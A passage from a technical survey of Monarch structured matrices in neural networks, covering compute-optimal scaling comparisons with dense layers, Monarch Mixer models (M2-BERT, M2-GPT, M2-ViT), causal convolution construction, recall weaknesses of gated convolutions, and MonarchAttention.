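Using fewer blocks makes the matrix more flexible. At n = 1024 with four blocks, the slices are 256 by 256 and can have rank up to 64, instead of 32 by 32 with rank one. The experiments therefore show that cutting a layer's parameters to a half or a third can preserve quality on these tasks, but not that quality holds when the share of parameters kept shrinks as the layer grows, as sub-quadratic growth requires.

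### Does the structure help at equal compute?

Later groups examined whether structured layers use a fixed amount of computation better than dense layers do. In *Compute Better Spent*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2024) first worked out how to train them. Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent, changes every weight by a similar amount at each step. An output that sums over more inputs therefore changes more, so the learning rate should be inversely proportional to the number of inputs. In a Monarch factor, each output sums only over the width of one block. With four blocks, the learning rate should be about four times as high as in a dense layer of the same width. The weights' starting values need a similar adjustment.

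Without these changes, structured layers often did much worse than dense ones. Dao and colleagues had used the same learning rates for both, so their results may understate what Monarch layers can do.

Qiu and colleagues also proposed a broader family called Block Tensor-Train (BTT), which allows each slice to have rank r instead of rank one. At r = 1 it is the Monarch matrix, and at r = √n it can represent any matrix. On ImageNet, BTT matched the accuracy of a dense ViT-S/32 with 3.8 times less compute, and it was also more efficient in small GPT-2 models. They attribute this to width, because a structured layer can hold many more features than a dense one for the same number of FLOPs. These comparisons measure operations, not running time, and the implementation had considerable overhead for small matrices.

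Much of the same team then reached a less favourable result in *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices* (Potapczynski, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Language models usually train on so much text that they see little of it twice, and compute is the main limit. The team therefore measured compute-optimal scaling, which is how the lowest achievable loss falls as training compute grows, when each compute budget is divided optimally between model size and data. They trained GPT-2 models with 120,000 to 76 million parameters and model dimensions from 256 to 4,096, using a simplified alphabet of 96 characters. They searched a continuous range of two-factor structures, including low-rank, Monarch and BTT matrices.

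No structure scaled noticeably better than dense layers. Structures scaled worse if they had low rank or reused the same parameter several times in one multiplication, and these two properties explained most of the differences. Structures with full rank and no reuse, including Monarch matrices with √n blocks, were almost indistinguishable from dense layers. The result held with GPT-2's ordinary vocabulary and, broadly, for image generation and a synthetic task, although many structures beat dense layers in the smallest image models.

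A wide model built with the sub-quadratic version of Monarch matrices reaches about the same loss as a narrower dense model for the same training compute. Potapczynski and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier gains by noting which resource each experiment held fixed. Structured layers can still outperform dense ones when data is scarce, as on ImageNet, or when the constraint is model size or the resources needed to run the model.

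Combining structure with a mixture of experts, in which each input uses only some of the parameters, gave a larger gain. BTT-MoE replaces every dense layer with several Monarch matrices and a small selector that picks two of them for each input. With 16 matrices per layer, it needed 5.3 times less training compute than a dense model to reach the same loss, compared with 4.1 times less for a standard mixture of experts. Selecting among low-rank or dense matrices in the same way reduced compute by only about a factor of two, so the Monarch structure contributed to the gain.

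### Tests on larger models

Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024), in *Building on Efficient Foundations*, trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They changed only the MLP layers, and one of their replacements, BlockShuffle, is essentially a Monarch matrix. All versions of the largest model trained on the same amount of text:

| MLP layers | Share of MLP parameters | Training time (hours) | Perplexity |
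|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 352 | 12.46 |
| Low-rank | 63% | 302 | 12.86 |
| BlockShuffle | 63% | 331 | 12.98 |
| Low-rank | 32% | 260 | 13.55 |
| BlockShuffle | 32% | 285 | 13.81 |

BlockShuffle was slower and less accurate than the simpler low-rank layer at both sizes, which conflicts with the finding that full rank is better. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues tried few settings for BlockShuffle. The structured layers were also harder to train, with sudden jumps in the loss at high learning rates. Adding a temporary dense layer that fades out during the first half of training narrowed BlockShuffle's perplexity gap at 32% from 1.3 to 0.6, but only when the structured model used as many training FLOPs as the dense one.

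Wei and colleagues found that loss fell more steeply with compute for structured models than for dense ones, which would favour structured models at larger sizes. However, they chose the amount of training text to suit the dense models and did not look for the best balance of model size and text for the structured ones. This makes the evidence weaker than a compute-optimal comparison, and the extrapolated advantage is uncertain.

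Monarch layers can also reduce the optimizer's computation. Muon, an alternative to Adam, adjusts each update so that its singular values are all close to one, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the matrix size. Splitting a square layer into two factors of four blocks each cuts this computation eightfold. *Monarch-Muon* (Miasnikov, Kabirov and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination on a 257-million-parameter model and on a mixture of experts with 1.03 billion parameters. In the larger model, two-block Monarch layers trained with Muon reached a loss of 2.68, matching a dense model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, with 25% fewer parameters. The dense model trained with Muon did better, at 2.65, and using four Monarch blocks raised the loss to 2.75. In the smaller model, every Monarch version did worse than both dense ones.

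They also timed training steps for models of up to 6.89 billion parameters, without training them to completion. At that size, a step on Nvidia's H100 took 1,639 milliseconds with four-block Monarch layers and Muon, 2,987 with dense layers and Muon, and 1,724 with dense layers and AdamW. Most of the time saved over dense Muon was in the optimizer. The rest of the step took about 1,334 milliseconds with Monarch layers and 1,699 with dense ones, a speedup of only 1.27 times, well below the doubling measured on V100s in 2022. At 257 million parameters, the Monarch version was slower than both dense versions.

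In *Memory-Efficient Acceleration of Block Low-Rank Foundation Models on Resource Constrained GPUs*, Abillama, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a finished model, Meta's language model Llama-7B, runs when Monarch layers with half the parameters replace its dense layers. On an Nvidia A40, processing many words at once took 1.14 to 1.68 times as long as with dense layers. With 16 blocks, a typical layer turns 4,096 inputs into 16,384 intermediate numbers per word, and moving these through memory took more time than the reduced arithmetic saved. The slowdown disappears when the model generates one word at a time, because fetching the weights then takes most of the time and Monarch layers have fewer of them. New GPU programs that combine the multiplication with the permutation also recovered a speedup for longer inputs.

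Accuracy fell far more than in BERT. Compressing Llama-7B twofold with Monarch matrices raised its WikiText-2 perplexity from 9.37 to 19.54 and lowered its average score on reasoning tasks from 66.1% to 49.8%. Low-rank compression did considerably worse on perplexity, at 26.33, and slightly worse on the reasoning tasks, at 48.4%. Even the nearest Monarch matrix, which the projection finds, may be a poor approximation of the original weight matrix.

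### Later uses of Monarch weights

In fine-tuning, a Monarch matrix can be added to the dense weights instead of replacing them. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original matrix unchanged and learns a low-rank correction. *SaMA* (Nguyen and Tong, 2026) uses a rectangular generalization of the Monarch matrix for the correction, which can reach rank r² with as many parameters as LoRA needs for rank r. On eight commonsense reasoning tasks with Llama 2 7B, SaMA averaged 83.6% with trainable parameters equal to 0.10% of the model's total. LoRA averaged 77.6% with 0.83%, and fine-tuning all the weights gave 83.0%.

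The block structure also suits chips that multiply inside their memory, which avoids moving the weights. A simple layout wastes most of the memory array. With 32 by 32 blocks in a 256 by 256 array, only 12.5% of the cells hold useful values. de Lima, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs*, packed blocks from several matrices into the same array. In simulations, this used less than a quarter of the memory that dense layers need and cut time and energy by a factor of more than 1.7.

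Probabilistic circuits, which are models that can calculate exact probabilities, use Monarch matrices with the number of blocks needed for sub-quadratic growth. Their layers can be far wider than a Transformer's. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of hidden states from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. A dense matrix of that size would have 275 billion entries, while the Monarch version has about 800 million. On a character-level text benchmark, the wider model reached 1.57 bits per character, down from 1.69, and Monarch circuits did better than dense ones at every compute budget tested. Three or four factors reduced the FLOPs further, but storing the extra intermediate values took so much memory that two factors remained the practical choice.

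## Monarch Mixer: replacing attention as well as dense layers

The Monarch layers of 2022 addressed the quadratic growth of compute in dense layers but not in attention, where compute grows as the square of the text's length. Fu and colleagues designed Monarch Mixer, or M2, to remove the quadratic growth from both. It uses Monarch matrices to combine information across positions (sequence mixing) and to combine the features at each position (dimension mixing).

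### More than two factors

Fu and colleagues first extend the Monarch matrix from two factors to p. A Monarch matrix of order p has the form

M = P₁B₁ P₂B₂ … PₚBₚ P₀,

where each P is a fixed permutation and each B is block-diagonal. If the blocks have size N^(1/p), each factor has N^((p+1)/p) entries, so multiplying by all p factors takes O(pN^((p+1)/p)) operations. For N = 4,096, the formula gives these counts:

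| Factors | Block size | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 2 | 64 | 524,288 |
| 3 | 16 | 196,608 |
| 4 | 8 | 131,072 |
| 12 (butterfly) | 2 | 98,304 |

Two factors cut the work 32-fold. Going from two to twelve cuts it only another 5.3-fold, and each added factor requires another reordering of the data and makes the blocks smaller, so they suit tensor cores less well.

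### The two equations of a layer

The input X is a table with a row for each of N positions and a column for each of d features. An M2 layer computes

X̃ = M₂(K ⊙ M₁X)

Yᵀ = M₄ σ(M₃X̃ᵀ).

In the first equation, M₁ and M₂ are N by N Monarch matrices that mix the positions within each column, K is a table of learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the second equation, M₃ and M₄ are d by d Monarch matrices that mix the features of each position, with a simple nonlinear function σ between them. This makes the second equation an MLP with Monarch matrices in place of dense ones.

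The first equation becomes a long convolution when M₁ is the Fourier transform and M₂ is its inverse. A convolution computes

yᵢ = k₀xᵢ + k₁xᵢ₋₁ + k₂xᵢ₋₂ + …,

so the weight given to another value depends only on its distance. The list of weights k is called the kernel, and in a long convolution it can be as long as the text. The Fourier transform turns convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication, with K as the transform of k.

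The kernel (0, 1, 0, 0) moves every value in the input (1, 2, 3, 4) one place along. The transforms of the input and kernel are (10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i) and (1, −i, −1, i). Multiplying matching entries gives (10, 2 + 2i, 2, 2 − 2i), and the inverse transform turns this into (4, 1, 2, 3), with the last value wrapped around to the front.

A plain convolution applies the same weights to every text, whereas attention computes its weights from the text's content. The language models therefore use gated convolutions of the form A ⊙ M₂(K ⊙ M₁(B ⊙ C)), where A, B and C are projections of the input. The gates strengthen or suppress values before and after the convolution depending on the text's content, but the kernel stays the same.

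### Speed of the mixing operation

Fu and colleagues timed the operation in the first equation against multiplication by a dense N by N matrix, using order-2 matrices with blocks of size √N:

| N | Reduction in FLOPs | Dense utilization, A100 | M2 utilization, A100 | Speedup, A100 | Speedup, RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 16× | 63.0% | 4.8% | 1.2× | 2.2× |
| 16K | 32× | 78.0% | 12.7% | 5.1× | 10.5× |
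| 64K | 64× | 80.0% | 25.6% | 20.6× | 27.0× |
| 256K | 128× | out of memory | 42.8% | over 55× | over 69× |

At N = 4K, M2 needs 16 times fewer FLOPs than the dense matrix, but the A100 runs it at a 13 times lower share of peak speed, which cancels nearly all of that reduction. Moving data for the permutations takes most of the time. As N grows, the reduction in FLOPs and the share of peak speed both rise, so the speedup grows quickly. The RTX 4090 does better because its cache is larger and faster.

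These sizes are realistic for text lengths but not for the model dimensions Fu and colleagues used. Their language models had between 768 and 1,792 features per position, fewer than the smallest size in the benchmark, where the A100 speedup was already down to 1.2 times. The benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence for replacing attention on long texts than for replacing MLP matrices at these widths.

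### Keeping later words out of view

A GPT-style model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Training makes the predictions for all positions in one pass, so the model must be causal, meaning that the output at each position doesn't depend on later positions. Otherwise, the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

Masking makes attention causal by setting every weight on a later position to zero. Masking a Monarch matrix generally destroys its factored form. The roughly N²/2 remaining entries would then have to be handled individually, so the amount of computation would again grow quadratically.

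For a convolution, the problem is wraparound, as in the four-point example, where the last value moved to the first position. The usual remedy is to pad the input with zeros. With the same shift, an eight-point convolution turns (1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0). The first four outputs are (0, 1, 2, 3), and none of them depends on a later input.

Fu and colleagues extended this remedy to learned Monarch matrices by treating vectors as polynomials. The input becomes u(Z) = u₀ + u₁Z + u₂Z² + … and the kernel becomes k(Z) = k₀ + k₁Z + k₂Z² + …. The coefficient of Zⁱ in their product is k₀uᵢ + k₁uᵢ₋₁ + … + kᵢu₀, which is entry i of their causal convolution. Multiplying by k(Z) never lowers a term's degree, so uⱼ cannot affect the coefficient of any power below Zʲ.

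The Fourier transform evaluates a polynomial at the N roots of unity, the complex numbers for which Zᴺ = 1. Multiplying the values of two polynomials gives the values of their product, and the inverse transform recovers its coefficients. Because Zᴺ = 1 at these points, a term of degree N or more wraps around to a lower degree.

A learned Monarch matrix replaces each power Zʲ with a learned polynomial

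qⱼ(Z) = ℓₘ(Z) · rⱼ(Z^√N),

where m is the remainder when j is divided by √N. The left block-diagonal factor determines ℓ, and the right one determines r. The construction then imposes two conditions:

- **Minimum degrees.** ℓₘ has no term below degree m, and rⱼ has none below degree ⌊j/√N⌋, the whole part of j/√N. For N = 16 and j = 6, ℓ₂ starts at Z² and r₆ starts at Z⁴, so q₆ starts at Z⁶. In general qⱼ starts at Zʲ, as the plain power did, so input j contributes only to output j and later ones. If q₆ had a constant term, input 6 could leak into output 0.
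- **Room for the product.** The text fills less than half of the N places, and zeros fill the rest. The polynomials for the first half have degrees below N/2, so their products stay below degree N and nothing wraps around.

With two factors, the operation is causal and takes O(N^(3/2)) time, but the text must be padded to roughly twice its length. The proof for learned matrices of higher order p requires padding to about 2ᵖ times the length. With that padding, and counting only the leading terms, three factors would need fewer operations than two only for texts longer than about 370,000 positions. Fu and colleagues leave open whether doubling the length is enough for every order.

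### M2-BERT

BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so its replacement, M2-BERT, doesn't need to be causal. It uses gated convolutions in both directions. The kernels are learned, but M₁ and M₂ are fixed as the Fourier transform and its inverse. Fu and colleagues report one small test of learning the sequence matrices instead. On CIFAR-10 images presented as sequences of pixels, this raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5%.

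In the MLP, a single block-diagonal matrix replaces each dense matrix, so the order is one. Fu and colleagues give the setting as b = 4. They define b as the block size of a Monarch matrix, but in the model code that Fu published as *Monarch Mixer-BERT*, the 4 is the number of blocks. Each matrix therefore has a quarter as many parameters as the dense matrix it replaces, and this ratio is the same at any model width because the number of blocks is fixed.

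One block-diagonal factor cannot mix all the features, because each output depends on only a quarter of the inputs. The projections before and after the convolution do the rest of the mixing, and the code implements them as ordinary dense layers. With d features, the projections have 4d² parameters and the MLP has 3d², so more than half of these parameters are still in dense matrices. M2-BERT's compute is sub-quadratic in sequence length but still grows as the square of the model dimension.

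Fu and colleagues trained M2-BERT on web text and fine-tuned it on the GLUE language tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 79.6 |
| M2-BERT-base | 80M | 79.9 |
| M2-BERT-base, wider | 110M | 80.9 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 82.1 |
| M2-BERT-large | 260M | 82.2 |
| M2-BERT-large, wider | 341M | 82.8 |

The smaller M2 models match BERT with 27% and 24% fewer parameters. The BERT scores come from the original 2018 model, which was trained on different data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the architecture. When they first announced the model, Fu and colleagues also reported that scores varied by up to half a point with the fine-tuning settings, more than the 80M model's 0.3-point lead. The M2 models were trained and fine-tuned on passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these scores give little evidence of how well they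 handle long texts.

The speed advantage depends strongly on the baseline. The next table gives tokens processed per millisecond on an A100. The Hugging Face version is a widely used standard implementation, and the FlashAttention versions are better optimized.

| Model | Length 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Hugging Face (110M) | 206 | 131 | 71 | 39 | out of memory |
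| BERT, FlashAttention (110M) | 367 | 350 | 257 | 179 | 102 |
| BERT, FlashAttention (79M) | 433 | 425 | 335 | 217 | 123 |
| M2-BERT (80M) | 386 | 381 | 379 | 354 | 320 |

At sequence length 4,096, M2-BERT is 9.1 times as fast as the Hugging Face version of BERT, the figure Fu and colleagues give in their abstract, but only 2.0 times as fast as BERT-base with FlashAttention. Part of that advantage comes from having fewer parameters. Compared with a BERT of the same size with FlashAttention, M2-BERT is about 10% slower at 512 and 1,024, 1.6 times as fast at 4,096, and 2.6 times as fast at 8,192. On a CPU, it was slower than BERT-base at 512 and 6.5 times as fast at 8,192.

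An earlier version with 55 million parameters also trained faster. With texts of length 4,096, it took 5.5 hours on eight A100s to reach 50% accuracy at filling in hidden words, compared with 13.2 hours for a 110M BERT with FlashAttention. At length 512, the times were 2.5 and 2.7 hours. But after fine-tuning, it did worse than fully trained BERT models, and the final M2-BERT replaced it.

### Images and text generation

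M2-ViT applies the same approach to images. On ImageNet it reached 79.5% accuracy with 45 million parameters, compared with 78.5% for ViT-B with 87 million. The 2022 ViT-B with Monarch layers, which kept attention, had already reached 78.9% with fewer parameters than M2-ViT. In Swin-V2, a stronger image Transformer, replacing attention and the MLPs lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%, though Fu and colleagues did not tune the settings for that test.

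M2-GPT generates text and so needs the causal construction. It builds on Hyena, an attention-free model from Ré's group and collaborators that uses long gated convolutions. Fu and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and measured perplexity after three amounts of training:

| Model | 5B tokens | 10B tokens | 15B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (125M) | 13.3 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
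| Hyena (155M) | 13.1 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| M2-GPT (145M) | 12.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| Transformer (355M) | 11.4 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Hyena (360M) | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| M2-GPT (360M) | 11.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 |

At the larger size, M2-GPT's perplexity lead over the Transformer shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and then 0.1 with more training. The lead holds up better at the smaller size, but M2-GPT has 16% more parameters there. The results show that a model without attention can match a Transformer's perplexity at this scale, but they do not establish a lasting advantage.

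Fu and colleagues removed the MLP layers from M2-GPT and made the model wider to compensate, so it does not test Monarch matrices as replacements for dense layers. Each layer keeps four dense d × d projections. With d = 1,344 and 40 layers, these have about 289 million parameters, or four fifths of the total. The model's compute therefore still grows quadratically with d. Fu and colleagues also had not optimized M2 for inference.

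### Faster convolutions and long documents

Because the sequence matrices in M2-BERT are fixed Fourier transforms, any FFT implementation gives the same result. The published model code uses PyTorch's FFT by default, and users can add a faster implementation, FlashFFTConv. *FlashFFTConv* (2023) splits the Fourier transform into Monarch factors so that tensor cores can do most of the arithmetic. Splitting the factors again saves more FLOPs but adds permutations and therefore data movement, so the better choice depends on whether arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck. For 65,536 points, two factors need 512 multiplications per point and four need 64.

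M2-BERT was mainly used to search long documents. Search systems often convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and look for documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. Most embedding models accept only about 512 tokens, or two pages. *Long-Context Retrieval Models with Monarch Mixer* (2024), a post from Ré's group, Hazy Research, introduced versions of M2-BERT for up to 32,000 tokens, along with LoCo, a benchmark for retrieving long documents. Jon Saad-Falcon, Fu and Simran Arora trained the models on a mix of short and long texts, because queries are usually short and documents can be long.

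Together AI, a company that sells access to AI models, supported the research and offered the retrieval models through its online service. Ré, Fu and a third colleague wrote the announcement on the company's site. The company has since withdrawn the version that accepts the longest inputs, *M2-BERT 80M 32K Retrieval*, from its standard service, according to the model's page. The corresponding base model, Together AI's *Monarch Mixer-BERT*, can still be downloaded from Hugging Face, where its page shows ten downloads in a month.

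### Poor recall and the return to attention

Convolutions have difficulty with recall. If a text gives a person's phone number and later mentions the person again, a model must find the earlier mention to predict the number. The distance to that mention varies from text to text. Attention can find the mention by comparing content, but a convolution's weights depend only on distance, and gates only partly fix this.

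M2 scored between 98.7% and 99.4% on a synthetic recall test with a vocabulary of 20 symbols and sequences of up to 128,000 symbols, which suggested that recall was not a serious problem. Two months later, a team that included Ré and several other M2 authors found in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) that poor recall was a major weakness of gated convolutions. They trained 17 language models, and the gated convolutions, including Hyena, had perplexities up to 2.1 points worse than attention on the Pile. Failures to recall earlier parts of the text explained 82% of the gap. On such recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

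They attribute the discrepancy to the synthetic tests, which required only one lookup per sequence, whereas real text requires many at varying distances. Adding attention over only selected earlier positions closed 97.4% of the gap while keeping computation sub-quadratic. M2-GPT's perplexity is an average over all words, so it can hide poor performance on the minority that require recall.

*MonarchAttention* (Yaras, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monarch matrices to approximate attention instead of replacing it with convolutions. For each position, attention computes the nonnegative weights, summing to one, that maximise the weighted average of the comparison scores plus the weights' entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *MonarchAttention* solves the same problem with the N by N table of weights restricted to Monarch form. Its algorithm alternates between the two Monarch factors,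 improving one while holding the other fixed, and never builds the full table. The number of operations grows as N√N instead of N².

Unlike M2's kernels, the weights in this method still depend on the content of the text, and the method can replace attention in a trained Transformer without further training. It ran 1.4 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, a faster successor to FlashAttention, at sequence length 256, 4.5 times as fast at 4,096 and 8.2 times as fast at 16,384. In 2026, *VMonarch* and *MonarchRT* applied Monarch approximations of attention to video generation. Video suits the structure because its positions already form a grid, with frames along one axis and positions within a frame along the other.
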